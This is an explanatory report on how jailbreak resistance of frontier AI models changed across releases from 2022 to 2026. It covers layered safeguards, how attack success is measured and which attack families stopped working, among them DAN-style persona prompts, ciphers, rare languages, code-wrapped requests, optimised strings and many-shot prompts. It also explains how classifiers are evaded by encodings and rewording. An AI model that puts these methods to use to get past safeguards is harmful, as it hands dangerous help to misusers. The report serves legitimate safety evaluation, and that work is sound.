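# Jailbreak resistance of frontier AI models across successive releases, 2022 to 2026

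## What a jailbreak is and what stands in its way

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other developers train their models to turn down requests such as those for working malware or help with a biological weapon, and users have looked for ways around those refusals since the first version of ChatGPT. New models arrive every few weeks. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major releases in 2026 up to mid-November from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta alone. As models get better at biology and hacking, it matters more whether each generation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date) is harder to jailbreak than the last.

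A few systems have become much harder to jailbreak in a few domains. Elsewhere the gains are small or absent, and some releases were easier to jailbreak than the models they replaced. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks developers' defences by arrangement with them, reports one measurement of the gains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system on biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and a new attack. AISI names neither system, so the fortyfold gap shows how far the best defences had improved, but not whether any one developer's model improved on its predecessor. The testers eventually broke the second system too, as they had every system they had tested among models released up to October 2025.

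By July 2026, the differences in jailbreak resistance between developers were at least as striking as the differences between years. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four current models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a reusable jailbreak. The attacks broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 and xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58.

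### One bad reply and a reusable method

Much of the public confusion about jailbreaks comes from using one word for two things. A user who coaxes a single offensive reply out of a chatbot has, in a sense, jailbroken it. Someone who wants to carry out a dangerous project needs dozens or hundreds of accurate answers, and so needs a method that keeps working from one question to the next. AISI's Xander Davies compares such a method to a recipe in *State of Jailbreaks*. Researchers call it a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks.

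A single model's resistance to jailbreaks can vary sharply by subject. Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The developer had focused its effort on the biological requests. A system card (the document in which a developer reports its safety tests) can therefore truthfully describe strong defences while users post toxic replies from the same model.

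Research groups differ on how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or program that lets someone use the model as if its safeguards were absent. AISI likewise looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. FAR.AI requires the attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

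A report of "no universal jailbreak" depends as much on how hard the testers tried as on how they defined the term. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reports one that got the same model to assist with cyberattacks. Both findings can be true because FAR.AI's toolkit automatically recombined known techniques, and its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI itself warns that passing its tests does not certify a model as secure.

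Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of jailbreak that fall between the stray reply and the universal jailbreak. Minor jailbreaks unlock only behaviour that was probably harmless but that the developer blocked out of caution. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unlock only a specific dangerous behaviour.

The distinction became a policy issue in June 2026, after Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an attack. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July. It argued that the jailbreak was minor because Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese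 model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing a jailbroken model with whatever anyone can already use is a sensible test, and the industry has since based its rating scale on it.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of that scale in November 2026. The scale covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, explains that raters give zero to three points on each of four factors: what the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it, and how easily others can find it. The first factor matters most, and a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing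 tools scores zero on it, however badly the safeguards failed. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

Such a scale does not measure resistance, because its baseline moves. An earlier draft by Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been severe. The same output today would rate as informational, since every scanner now detects the flaw. A model's jailbreaks can therefore become less serious while its safeguards stay the same.

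### The path of one request

Safeguards, broadly defined, are everything a developer uses to prevent misuse, from training to account bans. Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic has described its layers of safeguards in some detail, though other developers use fewer layers or different ones. Suppose a user asks Fable 5 for ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic lists this among the things the model should never help with.

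Access control applies before a user sends any message. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gives it only to organisations it has approved. Everyone else gets Fable 5.

The user's message then goes to an input classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that screens text for signs of misuse, including known styles of jailbreak. If the classifier flags the message, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, responds instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safety training and should decline to write ransomware, but it can help with the many harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake.

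Classifiers block many innocent requests by design. A penetration tester, hired to break into a company's network, asks for much the same help as a criminal hacker, and no classifier can reliably tell them apart from the words alone. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block a range of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic maintains that the newer safeguards are just as robust, which matters for comparing generations, but so far the only support for this claim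 is the company's own statement.

A user may get past the input classifier by disguising the request. For example, AISI notes that the conversation can be in a language or encoding that the main model understands but the weaker classifier does not. This is one reason a more capable model can be easier to attack than its predecessor if the developer leaves the classifier unchanged.

The request now reaches the model, where the remaining defence is safety training, which teaches the model to decline or limit harmful answers. Its weakness is that the model has also learnt to be helpful and follow instructions. Business Standard describes jailbreaks as attempts to exploit the tension between safety and helpfulness, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as role-play or approaching it gradually over several messages.

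If the model starts to comply, developers can still check what it produces. Some run monitors over the model's reasoning before it answers. OpenAI is developing classifiers that track signals inside the model while it writes and can cut off an answer midway. An output classifier screens the text itself, and Fable 5's classifiers block harmful answers as well as harmful questions.

The last layer works after the conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so its staff can find attacks spread over many requests and work out how a new jailbreak got through. Developers can then close the attacker's account, retrain a classifier or both. AISI notes that developers can also learn about jailbreaks through bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report them.

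Anthropic calls this arrangement defence in depth and concedes that each layer fails sometimes. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company wrote that it suspects no developer can achieve perfect resistance at present, and that it aims to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and quick to detect. An attacker has to beat every layer with the same method, repeatedly, without losing the account. The layers also complicate testing, because an attack sent through Fable 5's ordinary interface tests all of them together, and if a classifier intervenes, Opus 4.8 writes the answer.

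### Chat apps, APIs and downloadable models

A chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai can have every layer described above. The developer controls the interface, the model and the accounts.

An API, the interface through which other companies build a model into their own software, can also have safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through its API with the safeguards in place, and the 30-day retention rule also applies to customers who reach the model through another company's cloud. But the account usually belongs to a business, and the developer may know little about the person typing. Some APIs also offer more freedom than the app does. AISI warns that new weaknesses may come from fine-tuning, in which customers continue a model's training on their own data, and from interfaces that lack some of the safeguards. Products sold under the same model name can therefore differ considerably in how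 well they resist jailbreaks.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learnt in training, and anyone can run it on their own hardware. Safety training is the only layer of protection contained in the weights, and AISI found that basic techniques remove it cheaply. Whoever runs the model can switch off any classifier supplied with it. The developer has no user account to close and cannot patch copies that others host. For these reasons, AISI reports more limited progress on open-weight models, though it sees early promise in removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. How precisely developers can do this remains unclear.

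### Which models succeed which

The table groups the main releases into lines so that each can be compared with its actual predecessor. Version numbers are a poor guide to which release came before which, because developers sell several tiers at once and rename them. Dates are those of first release, including previews. The November 2026 dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took them from the developers' pages.

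| Developer | Line | Releases in order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Main GPT line | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT (Nov 2022), GPT-4 (Mar 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5 (Aug 2025), GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026), GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) |
| OpenAI | Early reasoning models | o1 (Sep 2024), o3 (Apr 2025) |
| OpenAI | Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol (Sep 2026), GPT-6.2 Sol (Nov 2026) |
| OpenAI | Astra | GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 2026) |
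| Anthropic | Before the tiers | Claude (Mar 2023), Claude 2 (Jul 2023) |
| Anthropic | Sonnet, middle tier | Claude 3 Sonnet (Mar 2024), 3.5 (Jun 2024), 3.7 (Feb 2025), 4 (May 2025), 4.5 (Sep 2025), 4.6, 5 and 5.5 (2026) |
| Anthropic | Opus, upper tier | Claude 3 Opus (Mar 2024), 4 (May 2025), 4.1 (Aug 2025), 4.5 (Nov 2025), 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 (first half of 2026), 5 (Jul 2026), 5.5 (Sep 2026) |
| Anthropic | Mythos class, top tier | Mythos Preview (Apr 2026, restricted), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Jun 2026), 5.1 (Sep 2026), 5.2 (Nov 2026) |
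| Google | Gemini Pro | 1.0 (Dec 2023), 1.5 (Feb 2024), 2.5 (Mar 2025), 3 (Nov 2025), 3.1 (early 2026) |
| Google | Gemini Flash | 1.5 (May 2024), 2.0 (Dec 2024), 2.5 (Apr 2025), 3.5 to 3.8 (2026) |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Argon (Oct 2026), Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (Nov 2026) |
| xAI | Grok | Grok-1 (Nov 2023), Grok-2 (Aug 2024), Grok 3 (Feb 2025), Grok 4 (Jul 2025), Grok 4.5 (by Jul 2026) |

Anthropic's lineup is where readers are most likely to mistake a different tier for a new generation. Fable 5 came out after Opus 4.8 and has a higher number, but it did not replace it. Anthropic describes the Mythos class as a tier above Opus, kept Opus 4.8 on sale, and used it to answer the requests that Fable 5's classifiers caught. The Opus line then continued with Opus 5 and 5.5. When Anthropic reports that Fable 5 resists jailbreaks better than Opus 4.8, it is comparing two tiers with different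 sets of classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of progress from one generation to the next. Fable 5.1, by contrast, is a successor to Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models presents them as the next in the same class, again one model in two configurations, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the 5.2 models as upgrades in turn.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship. By November, Astra was the flagship and Sol was the model for everyday work, as FORSMILE reports in *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol therefore compares models with the same name, while comparing it with GPT-6 Astra compares successive flagships, and the two comparisons may give different results. The order is clearer within the newer lines, where GPT-6.2 Astra follows GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol follows GPT-6.1 Sol.

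Google dropped the labels Pro and Flash with Gemini 4. It places Neon between Carbon and Hydrogen, but the new names don't make clear which of the four models succeeds Gemini 3.1 Pro, so anyone claiming that Gemini became safer or weaker across that change has to name the two models being compared. xAI's main line is simpler because each Grok succeeds the last.

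## How resistance to jailbreaks is measured

Most studies measure jailbreak resistance by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful answer. The ASR depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, who judges the answers and how the tester sets up the model. Changing any one of these can move the ASR by tens of percentage points even if the model stays the same, so a tester comparing GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol needs to keep all three the same for both models.

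### The formula and the attempt budget

A tester starts with a list of *n* harmful requests, sends each one to the model up to *K* times, and has a judge (a person or another AI model) label the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual ASR in a form that simplifies to this:

$$ASR_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge labels at least one of the } K \text{ answers to request } i \text{ harmful}]$$

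The term after the sum equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With *K* = 1, the formula gives the share of single attempts that succeed, and with *K* = 100, the share of requests that the model answers harmfully at least once in 100 tries. Researchers call both numbers ASR, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that it is often unclear which one a paper reports.

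An attack's success rate over many attempts can be much higher than its success rate per attempt. If an attack works with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time then succeeds within 100 attempts 63% of the time, and one that works 0.5% of the time succeeds 39% of the time. A new release that cuts the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.5% therefore looks twice as resistant at one attempt but only about 1.6 times as resistant at 100. At 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeds against both the old and new models more than 99% of the time, so the score barely shows the improvement.

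Published comparisons have counted more attempts for one attack than for another. Chouldechova's team examined a study of two attacks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The study reported 89% success for repeatedly sampling the model under different settings and 31% for an attack that optimises a string of characters to append to the request. The 89% figure was based on the best of 392 answers per request, and the 31% figure on a single answer. The team likens this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

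They then tried repetition without a jailbreak, drawing 50 answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to each of 160 supposedly harmful requests at a high randomness setting. They got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect without raising the randomness. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when they sent each of 50 unmodified requests once. When they sent each request 100 times, at the default setting of a popular program for running models locally, half the requests succeeded according to their strictest judge.

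Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula cannot convert an ASR from one budget to another. Models are much more likely to answer some requests than others. Suppose a 1% average comes from one request in a hundred that the model always answers and 99 that it never answers. A hundred attempts at each would still give an ASR of 1%, not 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread in Llama 2. As they made its outputs more random, the average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But more requests moved from practically no chance of success to a small one, and the best-of-49 score rose.

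Attempts also depend on one another. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. On a commercial service, the developer may notice the failures and close the account.

One remedy is to report how reliably an attack works separately from whether it works at all. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collect ten answers to each attack prompt and record the average and highest harmfulness scores. They consider a single answer too unreliable to use, and note that GPT-4's answers varied even with its randomness set to zero. If a new release lowers the average but not the maximum, the attack still works but takes longer.

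### Refusing more often

For a single attempt, ASR splits into two factors:

$$ASR = \text{share of attack prompts answered} \times \text{share of those answers that are harmful}$$

In an invented example, Model A answers 40 of 100 attack prompts and gives harmful help in 20 of those answers, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. Model B answers only 10 of the 100 and gives harmful help in 5, so its ASR is 5%. When they answer, the two models are equally likely to give harmful help, but B's ASR is a quarter of A's because B refuses more prompts.

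B's refusals do stop those prompts, but their value depends on what else B refuses. If B refuses every prompt that mentions a pathogen, it also refuses students and vaccine researchers, and its developer will be tempted to make the next release refuse less. The ASR would then rise back towards A's. An attacker who finds a wording that B doesn't refuse has the same even chance of success as with A.

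A test can tell the two kinds of gain apart only if it also includes harmless requests. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experienced red-teamers wrote 500 single-message attack prompts about weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and crime and fraud, along with a harmless twin for each. One attack prompt asks for a retelling of a famous 1950 robbery with the thieves defeating modern security systems, and its twin asks only for the history of the robbery.

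The test gives each model a risk score and an over-refusal score. For every attack prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions to check whether an answer would help someone do harm. Three AI judges vote on each question, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts. It measures how much harmful content the answers contain, so it cannot be used as an ASR. The over-refusal score is the percentage of the attack prompts' harmless counterparts that the model refuses. The figures below come from Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public leaderboard for the test.

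| Line | Release | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5 | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.7 | 38.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4 | 24.4 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI reasoning models | o1 | 19.4 | 5.1 |
| OpenAI reasoning models | o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.5 | 53.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5 (March 2025) | 54.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5 (June 2025) | 61.7 | 1.6 |

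Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much worse risk score than its predecessor, but its predecessor had refused a fifth of harmless requests, so Anthropic gave up some protection for a more useful model. Sonnet 4 then cut the risk score by a third while refusing about as few harmless requests as 3.7 Sonnet, a real improvement on this test. It is less clear whether o3 improved on o1, because its risk score was only three points lower, about the margin of error on each score, and it refused more harmless requests.

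The scores are somewhat noisy. Knight's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a risk score of 66 in the original paper, well above either leaderboard figure. Two of the three judges, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also in the table, and the third is a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A follow-up, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), applies the same pairing to 1,235 attack prompts in English and Korean, so that testers can separate the effect of the language from the effect of a Korean or American setting.

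### What the judge counts as harmful

The crudest judge searches an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts anything without them as a successful attack. Nguyen's team compared this method with a classifier trained on human preferences and a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is. They ran eight kinds of attack against three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into languages that are rare in training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase search, the highest rate of the eight, but 2.7% according to the language model, the lowest. When the team read the answers to these translated requests from one of the models, Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

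Choosing the strictest judge would not resolve the disagreement, because none of the three was consistently the strictest. Attacks built on nested fiction scored 0% with the trained classifier and 37.3% with the language model. The team had no independent human labels, so it could not tell which judge was wrong. The models it tested are also small and mostly old, so the results give little indication of how large these effects are on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

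Using the same judge for two releases does not remove the problem either. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a short formula. Let α be the true success rate. The ASR that a judge reports will average

$$ASR = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both give harmful answers exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so it reports 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge.

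Researchers who attacked Claude 2.1 found that it had a way of answering safely that was rare in other models and that their judges often mistook for compliance. A developer that changes how its next model declines requests, perhaps by offering partial help instead of a flat refusal, may therefore raise or lower the model's ASR without changing how much harm the model does.

A judge's false positives also add up as testers allow more attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, its errors are independent, and each request gets 50 attempts, the measured success rate will be about 39.5% even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

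Some test requests are not harmful. In one widely used set of 160 requests meant to be harmful, Chouldechova's team found questions about how to succeed on adult dating apps. The set also included ten requests on political activities, for which the original researchers had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team found that only one of the ten clearly called for an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. Answering such questions is not a safety failure, so a later model is not safer because it refuses them.

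### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tries to separate the effect of a jailbreak from a model's ordinary behaviour. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, send each model 264 harmful requests in plain form, then send the same requests rewritten with known single-turn attacks. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share of safe answers under attack:

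$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

NVR stands for non-violating response rate. Across eight open-weight models and eleven kinds of attack, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

The gap measures how much a model's rate of unsafe answers changes under attack, but not how high that rate ends up. On requests about violent crime, the eight models gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time before the attacks and 16.7% after, a gap of 15.1 points. On sexual content, the rate went from 20.3% to 17.7%, a gap of −2.6 points. The models were therefore almost equally unsafe in the two categories under attack, despite the different gaps. For this reason, MLCommons bases its grades on the unsafe rate under attack and reports the gap beside them.

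Three of the models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps overall, meaning they behaved better under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, they may have misunderstood the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to decode their answers. Maple's team cannot yet tell which. The team adds that a model trained to reject anything resembling a jailbreak may also reject harmless prompts written in the same style.

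The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On 859 human-labelled answers, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Those error rates cannot apply to the benchmark's own results, because by the formula above the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers, and the benchmark reports 11% and 19%. Presumably the labelled set contained many more borderline answers than the benchmark did. The judge's error on the benchmark is therefore unknown, and Maple and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark's percentages as precise.

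The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark to 7.57, but MLCommons warns that the drop is not direct evidence of safer models, because it had changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the judge. The benchmark does not cover any Claude or Gemini model or the main GPT line. MLCommons left out closed models partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing.

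### Changing only the setting

Most jailbreak tests run a model in its default state, but businesses usually add a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a patient maths tutor" that the model reads before the user's first message. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ordinary instructions affect resistance. They generated attacks against seven older open-weight models in their default state, then sent the same attacks again after giving each model one of five system prompts describing a personality trait, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. None of the prompts mentioned safety, and none of them made a model answer the harmful requests without the attacks.

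With one attack, the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. With another, the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the ASR above its default level. Chance alone could explain that count. If the default were one of six interchangeable settings, at least one of the other five would have a higher ASR about five times in six, or 17 or 18 times in 21. The size of the shifts is better evidence that personality affects ASR, and so is a test with 15 role prompts that users had shared online, which moved one model's ASR from 14% to between 4% and 64%.

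Whether a new release looks more resistant than its predecessor can depend on the prompt used in the test. In the default state, one attack succeeded 88% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 90% of the time against its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, so they look about equally weak. With the extravert prompt, the rates were 80% and 38%, and the newer model looks far stronger. With the conscientious prompt, they were 76% and 86%, and it looks weaker. Park and colleagues suggest publishing a stability score alongside the ASR, equal to one minus twice the standard deviation of the ASR across settings. Llama 3 8B scores 0.88 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.62. Nobody has shown that the ASR varies as widely for current frontier models with classifiers around them.

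### Tracking several releases

Giving every model the same fixed set of prompts is the obvious way to compare releases over several years, but the test gets easier with age. Knight's team wrote the FORTRESS prompts in March and April 2025 against models then on sale, so those models faced attacks designed to beat them and later models did not. The 500 public prompts may also have entered the training data of newer models. Scale AI gives Claude Opus 4 a risk score of 27.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, a score of 20.5, both without extended reasoning. The drop could be due to better safety training or to the age of the prompts. Scale AI withholds some prompts to guard against contamination, and MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret, but secrecy doesn't stop the attacks from becoming outdated.

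Adaptive attacks avoid this problem because the attacker revises each attempt based on the model's answers. But these attacks also improve over time. If an adaptive attack succeeded 60% of the time against a 2024 model, and a newer one succeeds as often against a 2026 model, the 2026 model's defences may still be much stronger. A fair comparison would run the newer attack against both models, with the same budget and the same judge, which is possible only while the developer still offers the older model.

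Expert time, the hours a skilled red-teamer needs to find a working jailbreak, still distinguishes models when their ASRs are the same. With a generous attack budget, both systems in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison would have had the same ASR, even though testers took far longer to break the second. However, the measure depends on a small number of people who get better with practice, so a model can look weaker only because its testers had already spent months on its predecessor.

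FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a jailbreak put different models on a common scale without relying on particular people. Anyone with the same toolkit can repeat the measurement on the next release. But even if the safeguards have not changed, the cost falls when developers cut the price of using their models or someone publishes a better attack.

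## Which kinds of attack stopped working

The persona prompts that spread in ChatGPT's first year fail about 99% of the time on recent small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Ciphers and optimised strings of characters now mostly fail on leading models too. Developers have made less consistent progress against requests with a plausible excuse and against software that rewrites its prompt after every refusal. Most of these attacks still work on some strong open-weight models from 2025.

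Success rates from 2023 and 2026 are hard to compare because researchers ran different tests. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by running 13 published attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, with requests from one public list, HarmBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for the six attacks closest to the families in this section.

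| Attack | GPT-3.5 | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variations on ready-made prompts | 92.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Ciphers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Optimised text | 95.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Persuasion | 62.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 66.0 |
| Harmful request inside a harmless task | 83.0 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 81.0 |
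| Automated search | 67.5 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 54.5 | 80.0 |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 59.2 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 61.8 |

The GPT-3.5 column comes from a later re-test, so it only approximates what attackers achieved in 2023. The columns also differ in both developer and generation. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B came out in 2025 and was as easy to jailbreak as GPT-3.5, so newer models are not necessarily more resistant.

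### Persona prompts

People have shared jailbreaks since the day OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now", which told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. Persona prompts like this exploited a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. They were also hard to filter because they looked like ordinary users' role-playing games.

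Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The people who posted them had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks. The team grouped these by wording and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They then asked each model 390 questions, five times with each of the 55 prompts, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model.

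The 55 prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the more capable model was no harder to jailbreak. The best single prompt worked more than 99% of the time on both. The averages overstate the effect of the jailbreaks, though, because GPT-3.5 answered 97% of questions on topics such as political lobbying when asked directly. On illegal activity, the jailbreak prompts raised the share of questions answered from 5% to 52% for GPT-3.5 and from 1% to 54% for GPT-4.

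Shen's team then ran the same prompts on three snapshots of GPT-3.5 (dated versions that OpenAI keeps fixed). The average ASR was 68.5% on the March 2023 snapshot, 67.1% on June's and 10.3% on November's. The share of questions that GPT-3.5 answered without any jailbreak stayed at about 41%, so OpenAI had not made the model more cautious about the questions. The November snapshot refused to say what 1 + 1 is when one of the old jailbreak prompts came first. The team concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts.

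That safeguard was easy to evade. Light rewording brought the average ASR back up to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and raised the best prompt's ASR from 48% to as much as 86%. At best, rewording reversed about half of the drop in average ASR. Attackers usually needed fewer than ten tries.

By late 2025, rewording a harmful request was unlikely to be enough on its own to jailbreak a frontier model. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested models on a 2023 collection of role-play and manipulative-instruction attacks. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each withstood about 99% of the attacks, and Gemini 3 Flash withstood 95%.

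### Ciphers, rare languages and code

Developers do most safety training in plain language, mainly English. A request in a cipher, in a language rare in the training data or inside program code may therefore fail to trigger a refusal, even though the model can interpret it. The attack works only if the model is capable enough to decode the request and answer it. That probably explains why the cipher attacks in Xu's table succeeded 9.5% of the time against GPT-3.5 but 42.5% against the far more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

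Capability alone does not determine whether a model is vulnerable to ciphers, which worked on o1-mini only 0.5% of the time. In the aiXamine tests of late 2025, ciphers failed at least 96% of the time on the newest small or fast models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Translation into other languages has also become less effective, working 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 but 17% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 13% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2% on o1-mini.

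Hiding the request in a programming task has kept working for longer. Xu and colleagues measured success rates of 49.5% on GPT-3.5, 40% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% on o1-mini. Developers may find this attack harder to train against because code is one of the main things their customers pay for, and a model that refuses unusual code is a worse product.

### Optimised strings

In 2023, researchers automated the search for strings of characters that, when added to a request, make a model less likely to refuse. The software uses an open-weight model to calculate how each change to a string affects the probability that the answer will begin by agreeing, and keeps the changes that help. The resulting strings often look like gibberish. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains that the method needs access to a model's internals, but that the finished strings can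 also work on other models, including closed ones.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one set of such strings succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-3.5, 11% on GPT-4o and 1.67% on Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated queries raised these rates only to 94%, 13% and 2%. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is the stronger evidence of the method's decline, since both models belong to OpenAI's main line.

Another attack in the same category worked 12% of the time on a single try against Claude Sonnet 4 but 44% of the time with repeated queries. The approach also still works almost every time against some models, with success rates of 95% against Qwen3-235B (in Xu's table) and 99% against DeepSeek-V3.

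Gibberish is easier to filter than other disguises because honest users almost never send it. A filter can flag text that is too improbable to be ordinary writing without blocking many legitimate users.

### Many examples in one long prompt

If a prompt contains several questions answered in a certain style, a model tends to answer the next question in that style. By 2024, models could take in prompts as long as a book, and attackers could fill a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. They put the real request last, and the model continued the pattern by complying.

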